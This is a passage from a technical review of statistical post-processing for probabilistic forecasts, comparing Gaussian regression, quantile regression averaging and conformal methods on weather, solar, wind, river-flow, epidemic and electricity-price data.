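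The idea also works on quantile forecasts. The forecaster fits the quantiles on one part of the data and measures on the other part how far each outcome lies outside its interval, with negative distances for outcomes inside it. Each end of the interval then moves outward by the appropriate quantile of these distances, or inward if that quantile is negative. If it is 2 euros, QRA's interval of 41.4 to 64.8 from the earlier example becomes 39.4 to 66.8. Splitting the data leaves fewer days for fitting the weights, and QRA already has too few.

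Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* why this kind of guarantee is possible. They start with a method that is always calibrated on the data used to fit it, add the new day to the training data, and refit the method for every possible outcome of that day. If the days are exchangeable, the new day is like a random draw from the enlarged training set, on which the method is calibrated. One of the trial outcomes is the true one, so the resulting band of distributions must contain a calibrated forecast. Koenker's inequality shows that quantile regression is nearly calibrated on its training data, but Gaussian NGR lacks this property because its PIT histogram need not be flat even in the training window.

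The usual conformal guarantee holds only on average over all days, so the interval that covered 99.1% of calm days and 80.9% of the others would satisfy it. To address this, Allen and colleagues built conformal predictive distributions from methods with stronger in-sample calibration. One method sorts past cases into groups with similar predictors and uses the outcomes in each group as the forecast. The other uses isotonic distributional regression. Both did better than existing conformal distributions on European temperatures and on lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units. They still assume that cases are exchangeable.

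### Online conformal prediction on AI weather ensembles

An *online* version drops the exchangeability assumption by correcting itself as outcomes arrive. Asch and colleagues applied it to three AI-based weather ensembles. For a 90% interval, they take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ensemble and move both outwards by a padding $c_t$, which can be negative. After the lead time of $h$ days, the outcome shows whether the interval missed ($\mathrm{err}_t=1$) or not ($\mathrm{err}_t=0$). The padding then changes by

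$$c_{t+h}=c_{t+h-1}+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-0.1).$$

With a step size η of 0.5 degrees, a miss adds 0.45 degrees to the padding and a hit removes 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss. Summing the changes over $T$ forecasts gives the share of misses:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=0.1+\frac{c_{T+h}-c_h}{\eta\,T}.$$

The padding cannot grow without limit, because a very wide interval never misses and its padding then shrinks. The last term therefore goes to zero as $T$ increases, whatever the weather. The worst-case guarantee is weak over a few years. For temperatures within a range of 40 degrees, five-day forecasts and this step size, it ensures only that the share of misses after 1,000 forecasts is within 8.5 percentage points of 10%. Actual convergence was much faster, with coverage coming within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month.

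Correct long-run coverage is also a weak requirement. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. The test therefore needs a score such as the CRPS alongside coverage.

Asch and colleagues tested temperature and 12-hour precipitation worldwide from 2022 to 2024, up to 15 days ahead. They adjusted the quantile level instead of adding degrees, so one step size suited every climate. At a five-day lead time, the conformal intervals matched the target coverage almost exactly at every level, a clearer improvement than NGR's. The conformal forecasts had nearly the same CRPS as the raw ensembles.

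The comparison with NGR is less one-sided than the coverage results suggest. Asch and colleagues fitted the NGR coefficients to only the latest 30 days at each grid point, adding data from neighbouring points for precipitation. Windows this short tend to give noisy coefficients and narrow intervals, and they acknowledge that a more careful search for NGR settings might give a stronger baseline. NGR also corrects the centre of the distribution, whereas their conformal method only changes its width. They compared the CRPS of the conformal forecasts only with that of the raw ensembles, so it is unclear whether NGR's distributions were more accurate overall.

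The guarantee applies to all days together, so it does not extend to extremes. On days above the 95th percentile of the local climate, the conformal correction improved coverage for temperature but only slightly for precipitation. One likely reason is that the method moves both ends of the interval by the same amount, even though only the upper end needs to move when an ensemble misses heatwaves. Separate corrections for the two ends would probably help.

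The online update corrects each location, lead time, variable and level separately, so the adjusted intervals no longer form a consistent weather map. But it needs only a pair of quantiles, so it can be applied after any forecasting method, including NGR or QRA. NGR could correct the centre and let the width follow the ensemble spread, and the update could then remove the remaining coverage error. Asch and colleagues applied the update directly to the raw ensembles and did not test this combination.

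## Comparisons on weather, solar power and river-flow ensembles

Few studies compare NGR and QRA under those names on the same data. The two methods developed in different fields, and meteorologists more often compare NGR with *Bayesian model averaging* (BMA), which puts a distribution around each ensemble member and averages these distributions with weights based on past performance. *Using Non-Homogeneous Gaussian Regression to incorporate heteroscedasticity when post-processing air temperature forecasts* (Oghbaei and Arsenault, 2025) describes NGR and BMA as the two most common methods for post-processing probabilistic forecasts, and compares them with a hybrid of the two.

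Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies that compare some version of NGR with quantile regression on the ensemble. Quantile regression on the members is effectively QRA, even if the studies don't call it that, while regression on the ensemble mean and variance is QRM with an extra term for the spread.

### A test under both names: COVID-19

Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, compared NGR and QRA by name, though on epidemic forecasts. They combined several models' forecasts of four quantities in the four UK nations and seven English regions. Their NGR used the usual Gaussian equation with a weight for each model, fitted by minimising the CRPS. Their QRA had no intercept and took the models' quantiles as inputs, so its 95% quantile was a weighted sum of the models'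 95% quantiles. They also tried mixtures, which average the models' distributions with non-negative weights that sum to one.

The table gives the interval score, which is the Winkler score averaged over the median and the 50% and 90% intervals. Lower is better.

| Quantity | NGR | QRA | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| New hospital patients | 74 | 85 | 109 |
| Hospital beds occupied | 1,183 | 630 | 488 |
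| Intensive-care beds occupied | 126 | 106 | 190 |

On average, QRA beat NGR on three of the four quantities, but the results varied widely between areas. For intensive-care beds in Scotland, every model's forecasts had a strong bias in the training window. NGR and QRA could correct this bias, but a mixture could not, because its mean always lies within the range of its members' means. Bowman and colleagues caution that if hospitals under-report, the regressions learn to forecast the under-reported figure.

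Both regressions did badly when modellers changed a model in the middle of the epidemic, because the weights had been fitted to the old version. If QRA gives a model a weight of 1.4 and the new version of that model forecasts 100 more beds, the QRA forecast rises by 140, whereas the mean of a mixture that gives the model a weight of 0.4 rises by 40. Bowman and colleagues proposed a modified QRA that corrects for such jumps, and its first results were promising.

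The test gives only weak evidence for choosing between NGR and QRA. The detailed comparisons cover forecasts issued on only four dates, from 1 to 11 May 2020. The methods also had different inputs, since QRA used each model's quantiles while NGR used a single forecast from each model. Bowman and colleagues recommended extending NGR to use all the quantiles.

### River flow on the Sihl

Hydrologists have used both NGR and quantile regression, sometimes one after the other. Bogner, Liechti and Zappa (2017), in *Combining quantile forecasts and predictive distributions of streamflows*, worked on the flood-forecasting system for the river Sihl at Zurich, which takes as input a 16-member weather ensemble and a single run from a second weather forecasting system. They first corrected the river model's errors, mostly with neural networks that output quantiles. This gave them six forecasts, five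 corrected ones and the raw ensemble.

They then combined the six in three ways. NGR and BMA used only the median of each forecast. The *beta-transformed linear pool* used the whole distributions:

$$F(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Bigl(\sum_m w_mF_m(y)\Bigr),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the distribution function of a beta distribution. The sum is an ordinary blend of probabilities, which tends to be too wide when its parts are already calibrated, and the beta function can narrow it. With α = β = 2, a blended probability of 5% becomes 0.7%. With α = β = 1, the blend stays as it is.

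River flow is strongly skewed, so a Gaussian suits it poorly. Bogner and colleagues therefore mapped the flows onto a normal distribution by rank before applying NGR and BMA. Two days ahead, the raw ensemble was heavily underdispersed, while NGR, BMA and the beta-transformed pool all had nearly flat PIT histograms. The beta-transformed pool scored slightly better than NGR, which scored slightly better than BMA. Bogner and colleagues considered NGR an equally good choice because it was simple and needed little computation.

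Bogner and colleagues fitted the combinations to the latest seven days of hourly data. NGR had nine coefficients to estimate from those 168 hours, and river flows in successive hours are far from independent. Two pairs of inputs also each came from a single weather forecast processed in two ways. The NGR weights jumped from one hour to the next, which Bogner and colleagues thought might be a fault of the numerical search, but near-duplicate inputs in so short a window would also make the weights jump. The final comparison did not include quantile regression, so the study shows only that NGR performed about as well as the methods it is usually compared with.

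### Solar power in Hungary

Mayer and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, forecasting the output of seven Hungarian solar plants for each quarter-hour of the following day. They converted each of the 51 ECMWF forecasts into power with a chain of physical models that covers panel angle, shading between rows, cell temperature and inverter losses. They trained on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested on 2023, using only daytime hours.

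Their NGR used the normal distribution censored at zero and at full capacity. They fitted it separately for each quarter-hour, with up to 65 fits per plant and five coefficients in each. Their linear quantile regression was QRA with the control run and the 50 other members, sorted from lowest to highest, as predictors. It had 52 coefficients at each of 51 quantile levels, and they used one fit for all times of day.

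The table gives the scores as percentages of each plant's mean daytime output, averaged over the plants. A good forecast has a low reliability term and a high resolution term. The bias is that of the mean forecast.

| Method | CRPS | Reliability | Resolution | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | 7.63 | 36.14 | 9.79 |
| NGR | 18.95 | 1.66 | 32.54 | 5.19 |
| Boosted NGR, all times together | 18.96 | 1.53 | 32.40 | 4.16 |
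| Distributional regression network | 18.58 | 1.97 | 33.22 | 3.48 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 0.46 | 31.64 | 2.12 |
| Quantile regression neural network | 18.18 | 0.44 | 32.09 | 1.68 |

Quantile regression had a CRPS 1.6% lower than NGR's. Its forecasts were much better calibrated, with a gain of 1.20 points on reliability, but distinguished somewhat less well between good and bad days, with a loss of 0.90 points on resolution. Its CRPS was lower at all seven plants, by 0.16 to 0.48 points. The plants are all in one country and often share the same weather, so these results are not independent.

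The rank histograms agree with the reliability terms. Mayer and colleagues measured the histograms' unevenness by adding up how far each of the 52 bars was from an equal share. In the afternoon the sum was 0.94 for the raw ensemble, 0.20 for NGR and 0.10 for linear quantile regression. NGR overcorrected a little, leaving its distributions slightly too wide in the middle.

#### What a bell curve misses on a clear day

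NGR left more than half of the ensemble's bias in place, which is odd because its equation has a free constant that can correct bias. The likely reason is that the errors are skewed. When clear sky is forecast, solar output can hardly be higher than expected, but an unexpected cloud can make it much lower.

Suppose after such a forecast a plant produces 80% of its capacity on nine days out of ten and 40% on the tenth. The mean is 76% and the median is 80%. The CRPS of a narrow bell curve is close to the absolute error, which the median minimises, so minimum CRPS puts the centre of the curve near 80%. The mean forecast is then four points too high, and the curve leaves almost no probability for the cloudy day. A quantile regression can put its 50% quantile at 80% of capacity and its 5% quantile at 40%.

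The forecasts for the plant at Paks in April 2023 show this pattern. On clear mornings the censored-normal methods gave narrow intervals, while the intervals from the quantile methods extended far towards low output. Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024), in *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, found a related problem in forecasts of irradiance, the sunlight that reaches the ground. Post-processing cut the CRPS by up to 25%, but all their models kept a slight upward bias, largest around midday. They suggest that quantile methods could help because they allow skewed distributions.

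#### Separating shape from flexibility

The Hungarian results also show how much of the gain comes from dropping the normal distribution and how much from using a more flexible equation. The table rearranges four of the CRPS values.

| | Linear equation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Censored normal distribution | 18.95 | 18.58 |
| Separate quantiles | 18.65 | 18.18 |

Replacing the normal distribution with free quantiles lowered the CRPS by 0.30 points with linear equations and by 0.40 with networks. Replacing linear equations with networks lowered it by 0.37 with the normal distribution and by 0.47 with free quantiles. The two gains are similar in size and roughly additive. The comparison is not fully controlled, because NGR used only the control run and the mean and variance of the other members, while the other three methods used all the members.

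Reliability depended almost entirely on the distribution. The three methods that used a censored normal distribution had reliability terms between 1.5 and 2.0, while the four quantile methods that Mayer and colleagues tried had terms between 0.4 and 0.9. The distributional regression network had the worst reliability of the seven, despite its flexibility.

The comparison between NGR and linear quantile regression is imperfect because NGR had a separate fit for each quarter-hour, while linear quantile regression had a single fit for the whole day. This difference probably matters little, since boosted NGR also had a single fit for all times of day and its CRPS was practically the same as that of ordinary NGR.

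### Solar irradiance at six sites

If NGR's weakness on solar data is the shape of its distribution, a better shape should help. Le Gal La Salle, Badosa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Added-value of ensemble prediction system on the quality of solar irradiance*, using irradiance at six places with very different skies: Hawaii, Réunion, a desert site in Nevada, Palaiseau near Paris, Tiruvallur in India and Langley in Virginia. They averaged irradiance over three-hour periods, trained on one year and tested on the next.

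They used two versions of non-homogeneous regression, one with a normal distribution truncated at zero and the other with a GEV distribution, which can be skewed. The GEV's location depended on the ensemble mean and on the share of members that forecast exactly zero, and its scale depended on the average distance between members. They also ran three linear quantile regressions, which used as predictors the control run alone, the ensemble mean alone (as in QRM), and the ensemble mean and variance together.

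Quantile regression on the mean and variance and parametric regression with the GEV distribution had the highest skill overall, ahead of the same parametric regression with a truncated normal. The observed irradiance for a given forecast was clearly not Gaussian in the examples that Le Gal La Salle and colleagues plotted, so they suggest that choosing the distribution carefully can further improve this kind of regression.

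Quantile regression on the mean and variance adds only a variance term to quantile regression on the mean alone, so comparing the two also shows how much the spread improves the forecasts. Methods that used both mean and spread beat those that used only the mean, although the improvement was small in Hawaii.

A third solar study favours quantile regression more strongly. *Comparing calibrated analog and dynamical ensemble solar forecasts* (2024) applied NGR, BMA and quantile regression to a dynamical irradiance ensemble, which comes from repeated runs of a weather model, and to an analog ensemble, which consists of the outcomes that followed similar forecasts in the past. According to pv magazine, the researchers found NGR and BMA less suitable for both ensembles and quantile regression "the most appealing option".

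The same study shows that ranking ensembles before post-processing can be misleading. The raw analog ensemble was far better calibrated than the weather-model ensemble, with a reliability term of 0.6 watts per square metre against 8.2. After post-processing, the weather-model ensemble was ahead, with a CRPS of 49.0 against 51.7.

### Wind speed at 9,246 stations

For wind, the ranking partly reverses. Kocsis and Baran post-processed physics-based and AI ensemble forecasts of wind at 9,246 weather stations around the world, one to 15 days ahead. They fitted a truncated normal NGR and a quantile regression, both to the latest 60 days of data, and tested them over the 79 days from 13 September to 30 November 2025.

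Their quantile regression is more elaborate than QRA. The predictors are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the ensemble, and each enters through a smooth curve instead of a single weight. A penalty limits how much the curves wiggle, and constraints prevent quantile crossing. To avoid negative wind speeds, the regression forecasts log(wind speed + 0.01).

These curves need many more coefficients than NGR's four. Kocsis and Baran therefore fitted NGR to each station separately and the quantile regression to clusters of similar stations. They tried between 20 and 500 clusters and settled on 100, which gives about 92 stations and roughly 5,500 training cases per cluster.

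| Measure | Better method |
|---|---|
| CRPS | NGR up to day 7, but significantly only on days 1–3 (physics-based) or 1–4 (AI) |
| 5% quantile | Quantile regression, significantly at every lead time |
| 10% quantile | Quantile regression in general |
| 25% and 90% quantiles | NGR at short lead times, quantile regression at long ones |
| 75% quantile | NGR at short lead times |
| 95% quantile | NGR at short lead times, quantile regression significantly after day 7 |
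| Coverage of the 96% interval | Quantile regression |
| Flatness of the rank histogram | Quantile regression at all lead times examined |

NGR's advantage in overall score is limited to the first days of the forecast, which matter most to many users, and NGR was less well calibrated than quantile regression at those lead times. The data cover five months, with no northern-hemisphere winter or spring, so we can't tell from this study whether the ranking would hold through a stormy season.

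### Temperature and more flexible quantile methods

Temperature should suit NGR best because its forecast errors are often close to Gaussian, but two studies found gains from quantile methods more flexible than QRA.

*Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (Taillardat et al., 2016) compares quantile regression forests with NGR on four years of French ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind at 87 locations. A *quantile regression forest* uses many decision trees to group past cases with similar predictors, then takes its quantiles from the outcomes in the groups that match the current forecast. The forests were better calibrated than NGR, particularly when they also used other weather variables.

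*D-Vine GAM Copula based Quantile Regression with Application to Ensemble Postprocessing* (2023) tested a method that derives the quantiles from a model of how the predictors and the temperature vary together. Its best version had a significantly lower CRPS than boosted NGR at one third of the stations, while another version did so at only 1.5% of them.

The benchmark in that test was somewhat weak. Plain NGR significantly beat the raw ensemble at 98.7% of stations, but boosted NGR, which had more predictors, did so at only 90%. Extra predictors can harm an NGR equation as well as help it. Neither study isolates the effect of dropping the Gaussian assumption, because the quantile methods also had more flexible equations and, in the French study, sometimes more information.

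### Why the rankings differ

The quantile method was better calibrated on Hungarian solar power, on worldwide wind and at the French stations, as expected from the earlier comparison of the two kinds of fit. Calibration therefore does not explain the disagreement. The studies differ in their CRPS results, which also depend on how well a method distinguishes one day from another.

#### Shape

The solar results suggest that the shape of the outcome distribution matters. Solar power has hard limits at both ends and its forecast errors fall mostly on one side, so even a censored normal distribution has the wrong shape. The results from the six irradiance sites support this, since using the skewed GEV distribution was enough to make non-homogeneous regression perform as well as quantile regression.

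The shape of the distribution may also explain how the wind rankings change with lead time. One day ahead, the wind forecast is fairly good and its errors are roughly symmetric. Ten days ahead, the ensemble contains little information about the particular day, so the right forecast is close to the station's usual wind distribution. That distribution has a long upper tail, which a truncated normal lacks. This would explain why NGR falls behind at the 95% quantile after the first week.

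#### Data for each coefficient

The training data also differed greatly in size. A Hungarian plant supplied about 70,000 quarter-hours over four years, more than 1,300 for each of the 52 coefficients in a quantile equation. With that much data, the approximation by Bai and colleagues for the undercoverage of quantile regression gives only 0.03 percentage points at the 90% quantile. But the quarter-hours of one day share the same weather, and if each of the 1,460 days counted as a single case, the undercoverage would be 1.4 points. The true value lies somewhere between.

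The same equation fitted to a single wind station would have 52 coefficients estimated from 60 days of data. It would fit almost every outcome exactly and be useless for forecasting the next day. A forecaster therefore has to use fewer coefficients or pool data across stations.

Mayer and colleagues found that NGR performed worse with shorter training periods of one, two and three years. They did not report the same test for the quantile methods, so it is unknown how much data linear quantile regression needs to keep its advantage. They suspect that parametric methods may be the better choice when data are scarce, because a fixed distribution rules out nonsensical results.

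#### Local or pooled fitting

Kocsis and Baran suggest that NGR leads at short range because its four coefficients are few enough to fit at each station. By a rough calculation, estimating the two coefficients of NGR's centre from 60 independent days increases the variance of the forecast errors by a fraction of about 2/60. For a Gaussian forecast, the CRPS rises by about half that fraction, or 1.7%.

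A pooled fit has almost no such noise, but it treats all stations in a cluster alike. If the stations' own biases vary around the cluster average with standard deviation $b$, the CRPS rises by about $b^2/2$. Local fitting is therefore better when

$$b^2>\frac{2}{60},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b>0.18 .$$

Suppose the station biases within a cluster have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second at every lead time. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second one day ahead, then $b$ is 0.27 and the loss from pooling is 3.6%, about twice the loss from local fitting. If the errors grow to 2.5 metres per second ten days ahead, $b$ falls to 0.16, the loss from pooling falls to 1.3%, and pooling becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented and the calculation ignores the width coefficients, but the result matches the observed pattern, in which NGR leads in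 the first days and loses its lead in the second week.

Both raw wind ensembles had a higher CRPS than a forecast made only from a station's 50 latest observations, which also suggests that local errors are large.

The Hungarian study does not have this problem. It fitted NGR and quantile regression separately for each plant, so the quantile method had local coefficients, and it still had plenty of data to estimate them.

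#### The scale of the loss

A smaller difference in how the methods were fitted may also have put quantile regression at a disadvantage on wind. NGR minimised the CRPS in metres per second, the score later used to evaluate it, while quantile regression minimised the pinball loss of the logarithm of the wind speed. The logarithmic scale penalises a forecast of 0.5 metres per second when the outcome is 1.0 about 14 times as much as a forecast of 10.0 when the outcome is 10.5, although both are too low by 0.5 metres per second.

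With unlimited data and the right equation, this would make no difference, because the quantiles of the logarithm are the logarithms of the quantiles. With 60 days of data and approximate curves, the fit favours accuracy in light winds. This is consistent with the quantile regression's clear lead at the 5% and 10% quantiles and its weaker CRPS, though Kocsis and Baran did not test the effect.

#### The missing experiment

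These explanations overlap, and the published tests cannot fully separate them. The wind study changed both the method and the pooling. It could also have tested a truncated normal NGR fitted to clusters, as Baran and Lakatos used for other ECMWF wind forecasts. If that had lost to the clustered quantile regression, local fitting would explain NGR's early lead. Another useful test would be linear quantile regression on a few summaries of the ensemble, fitted station by station. Because it has only three coefficients, 60 days of data might be enough to fit it in the middle of the distribution, but hardly in the tails.

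Forecasters can combine NGR and quantile regression instead of choosing between them. *Combining quantiles of calibrated solar forecasts* does this because nobody knows in advance which variant will do best in a given situation. It post-processes ECMWF irradiance ensembles with five versions of quantile regression and five of NGR, then treats the ten sets of quantiles as a new ensemble. Constrained quantile regression averaging, fitted as a linear programme, weights the ten sets separately at each quantile level. The combined forecasts improved further on the separately calibrated ones.

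## Tests on electricity prices and monthly time series

The main recent tests on electricity prices and on monthly business series do not include NGR. A price forecaster usually has a few point forecasts, often from one model fitted to several windows, and no ensemble whose spread was designed to represent uncertainty. QRA and QRM are the standard methods for electricity prices, and the Gaussian methods tested against them are simpler or neural relatives of NGR. The simplest is a Gaussian centred on the point forecast, with a standard deviation taken from recent errors. This is the NGR equation with $a=0$, $b=1$ and $d=0$, so only $c$ has to be estimated. In other relatives, the width of the distribution varies with the size of recent errors or with market data such as expected wind power.

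None of these related methods adjusts the width of its predictive distribution to the disagreement among the forecasts. The results are therefore evidence about how well a Gaussian suits such data, but provide very little evidence about what NGR gains from using the spread.

### German and Spanish prices

In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) compared three ways of turning point forecasts into distributions. The test period ran from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2023, through the pandemic and the energy crisis. The point forecasts came from a LASSO regression on about 250 predictors, which they fitted separately to the latest 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. They then fitted each post-processing method separately to the latest 28, 56, 91 and 182 days and averaged the four resulting distributions.

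They tried three versions of QRA: one with the four forecasts as separate predictors, QRM, and one that fits a separate regression to each forecast and averages the resulting distributions. QRM was the fastest and most accurate, so the QRA results use it. The other two methods compared with QRA were conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression.

Isotonic distributional regression makes one assumption: if the point forecast rises, the probability of a price above any given level must not fall. Among all sets of distributions that obey this rule, it picks the one with the lowest CRPS on the training days. It can do so one price level at a time. Take four past days and the level of 58 euros:

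| Point forecast | Price | Price at most 58? | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 62 | 0 | ½ |
| 60 | 55 | 1 | ½ |
| 70 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The third column should never rise as the forecast increases, but it does between 50 and 60, so the method pools those two days and gives both their average. After this is done at every level, the distribution for a forecast of 50 or 60 has probability ½ on a price of 55 and ½ on 62. A new forecast of 45 lies halfway between 40 and 50, so its distribution is the average of theirs, with probability ½ on 38 and ¼ each on 55 and 62.

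The method needs no distribution family and no tuning, but it can only forecast prices that occurred in the training window. In the example, a forecast of 90 euros gets the same distribution as the highest past forecast, which puts all its probability on 75 euros.

The table gives the CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour, without the factor 2. The Spanish column averages the whole test period, weighted by days.

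| Method | Germany, 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, recent errors | 1.408 | 4.370 | 10.878 | 4.641 | 3.95 |
| QRM | 1.350 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 | 3.85 |
| Conformal prediction | 1.369 | 4.399 | 10.864 | 4.582 | 3.94 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.422 | 4.389 | 10.926 | 4.336 | 3.83 |
| Average of the last three | 1.310 | 3.970 | 10.199 | 4.215 | 3.68 |
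| Neural network | 1.342 | 5.395 | 13.375 | 5.265 | 4.16 |

The Gaussian benchmark did better than one might expect for such spiky data. Over the whole period, QRM's CRPS was only about 3% lower than the Gaussian's in both markets. This may be partly because the benchmark averages four Gaussians with different standard deviations, which gives it heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The gap was wider in the tails. For the 20 outermost percentiles, QRM's pinball loss in Germany was 13% lower than the Gaussian's in 2019–20, though only 1% lower in 2022.

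Averaging the three distributions helped more than choosing among them and gave a CRPS 4.4% below QRM's in each country. Lipiecki and colleagues computed Shapley values, which measure how much each method improves the combination, averaged over every order of adding the three. Isotonic distributional regression contributed most in both markets, and more than 75% in 2023, although QRM alone scored better in Germany. Its distributions from the four training windows also differed more from one another than those of the other two methods. It did best in fairly calm periods after turbulent ones.

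*From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) tests coverage in the same two markets over 2022–2024, using a simpler autoregression. QRM's 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing 93.4% of German and 93.5% of Spanish prices. Historical simulation came closer to 95%, with 94.5% and 94.9%, but was less accurate than QRM in both countries, as measured by CRPS.

### Neural networks that output a distribution

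The neural network in the table comes from *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022). For each of the next day's 24 hours, it outputs the parameters of a distribution, much like the distributional regression networks used for weather. But its inputs are market data, such as past prices, fuel prices, and forecasts of demand and renewable output, and training maximises the likelihood instead of minimising the CRPS. One version outputs the two parameters of a normal distribution, and the other outputs the four parameters of *Johnson's SU*, a transformed normal distribution with adjustable skewness and tail weight.

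On 554 German days in 2019–20, an average of four Johnson's SU networks had a CRPS of 1.304, compared with 1.662 for QRM on LASSO regressions. When Lipiecki and colleagues transformed the prices first and estimated the regression more carefully, QRM's CRPS on the same days fell to 1.350. Most of the original gap therefore came from the point forecasts rather than from how either method builds a distribution.

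When they reran the network with the same code and settings, it scored 1.342 instead of 1.304. They traced the difference to the input data. The forecasts of renewable output for 2015–2017 on the public data platform no longer matched those used in the original study, and in one hour they differed by 6,388 megawatt-hours. Revised inputs can therefore create or remove a 3% gap between two methods.

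The network did much worse in the energy crisis. In Germany in 2022, its CRPS was 26% higher than QRM's. Lipiecki and colleagues had kept the settings chosen on German data from 2015 to 2018, because a new search takes weeks, and they used the same settings for Spain. Retuning the network every few months might have helped. In 2019–20, soon after the tuning period, the network had the best tail score of all the methods in Germany.

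### A Gaussian driven by market data

The model in the price literature most similar to NGR is a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation both depend on predictors. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, fitted one to Spanish prices, using past prices, the calendar, and forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. They compared it with two versions of Johnson's SU distribution, one with constant shape parameters and one in which all four parameters depend on the predictors. They used a rolling two-year window for each model and tested on 2022 to 2024. The naive benchmark repeats an earlier day's price and adds Gaussian errors.

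| Distribution | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss, 1% | 5% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25.29 | 1.66 | 4.68 | 4.84 | 1.76 |
| Gaussian | 19.44 | 1.87 | 3.92 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
| Johnson's SU, constant shape | 21.89 | 3.53 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 1.38 |
| Johnson's SU, all four vary | 19.39 | 1.13 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 1.29 |

The Gaussian was as good as the most flexible model at the 95% quantile and nearly as good in the centre, but at the 1% quantile it did worse than the naive forecast. Its loss there, 1.87, suggests that its lower tail was too short. A price above the 1% quantile adds 0.01 to the loss per euro of distance, so quantiles that were merely too low would have to lie 187 euros below the price on average. Spanish prices averaged about 106 euros in those years, so most of the loss must have come from prices that fell below the quantile, which add 0.99 per euro.

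NGR would have the same problem, since adding the ensemble variance changes the width of the Gaussian but not its shape. Using another distribution doesn't necessarily fix this. Johnson's SU with constant shape was worse than the Gaussian everywhere except at the 99% quantile, and the large standard errors of its scores suggest that a few fits went badly wrong.

### Price spikes in Britain

In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) forecast hourly British day-ahead prices for every day of 2025, focusing on the hours that matter most to anyone exposed to price risk. Prices exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour in only 52 of the 8,759 hours, but the highest was £620, up from £430 the year before.

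Their three models were ordinary QRA on three point forecasts from a LASSO regression, a quantile regression forest, and a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. They then tried two ways of improving the LSTM's intervals. *Rolling conformal prediction* shifted the lower and upper ends by amounts calculated from the latest 60 days of errors. QRA combined the LSTM with the other models, using the models' quantiles at each level as inputs for the same level.

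| Method | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width | Coverage above £200 | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRA on three point forecasts | 6.52 | 89.3 | 37.4 | 6 | 71.2 |
| Quantile regression forest | 5.85 | 91.7 | 36.6 | 71 | 47.8 |
| LSTM | 5.59 | 89.5 | 32.5 | 12 | 51.2 |
| LSTM with conformal prediction | – | 90.0 | 34.1 | 19 | 51.7 |
| QRA of LSTM and forest | 5.23 | 89.3 | 32.8 | 65 | 44.1 |
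| QRA of all three | 5.14 | 90.0 | 32.8 | 65 | 44.1 |

The LSTM and the forest had almost equal overall scores, and their CRPS did not differ significantly. But the LSTM's intervals contained six of the 52 most expensive hours, while the forest's contained 37. According to Agrawal and O'Sullivan, this is because the forest builds its quantiles from actual past prices, so a spike from last winter stays in its distribution for similar hours, whereas the LSTM learns a smooth function from data with very few spikes, and its predictions drift back towards ordinary prices.

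Conformal prediction brought overall coverage to exactly 90% but covered only four more of the spikes. It adds the same amount to the upper end of the interval in every hour, so it can't widen the interval when a spike is likely. QRA could, because the forest's 95% quantile already rose in those hours and the regression gave the forest more weight than the LSTM at the outer quantile levels. At the central levels, it gave the LSTM more weight. Coverage above £200 rose from 12% to 65%, while the average interval became only 30 pence wider. The gain came from combining better models with different weaknesses. QRA on three similar point forecasts had good overall coverage but missed 49 of the 52 spikes.

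Coverage in hours selected for their high prices needs careful interpretation, because even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals contain fewer than 90% of those prices. In the simulation of the ideal and climatological forecasters, the ideal 90% interval contains only about 31% of the highest 0.6% of outcomes, and the British spikes also make up 0.6% of hours. A forecaster could raise this coverage by always exaggerating the chance of high prices. The pinball loss at the 95% quantile, which counts every hour, supports the same ranking, with 1.39 for the LSTM, 1.22 for the forest and 1.15 for the combinations. The 52 spike hours are still a small sample from a limited number of cold or windless days, and the test covers only one year.

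### Battery profits

A natural way to test a price forecast is to check whether trading on it makes money. Weron and Maciejowska simulated a one-megawatt-hour battery that charges in one hour and discharges in a later one. The trader picks the pair of hours with the highest median forecast profit, and does not trade if the forecast probability of a loss reaches a chosen threshold.

Profit depends on two prices, so the trader needs their joint distribution. QRM gives each hour a separate distribution, and Weron and Maciejowska combined them as if the hours were independent. Their own method, *Multiple Split*, repeatedly splits past days at random, fitting the price model on some and measuring its errors on the rest. It then adds each measured day's 24 errors, as a block, to tomorrow's forecast, which keeps the link between hours. Historical simulation does the same with the latest 182 days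 of errors, and a cruder version uses the model's errors on the days used to fit it.

The table shows German results for 2022–2024. All methods average over several estimation windows, except the one that uses errors from the fit. The last two columns give profit as a percentage of what perfect foresight would have earned, without and with an operating cost of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, roughly the grid fee for heavy industry.

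| Method | CRPS, prices | CRPS, profits | Coverage of 95% profit interval | Profit, no cost | Profit, cost of 40 |
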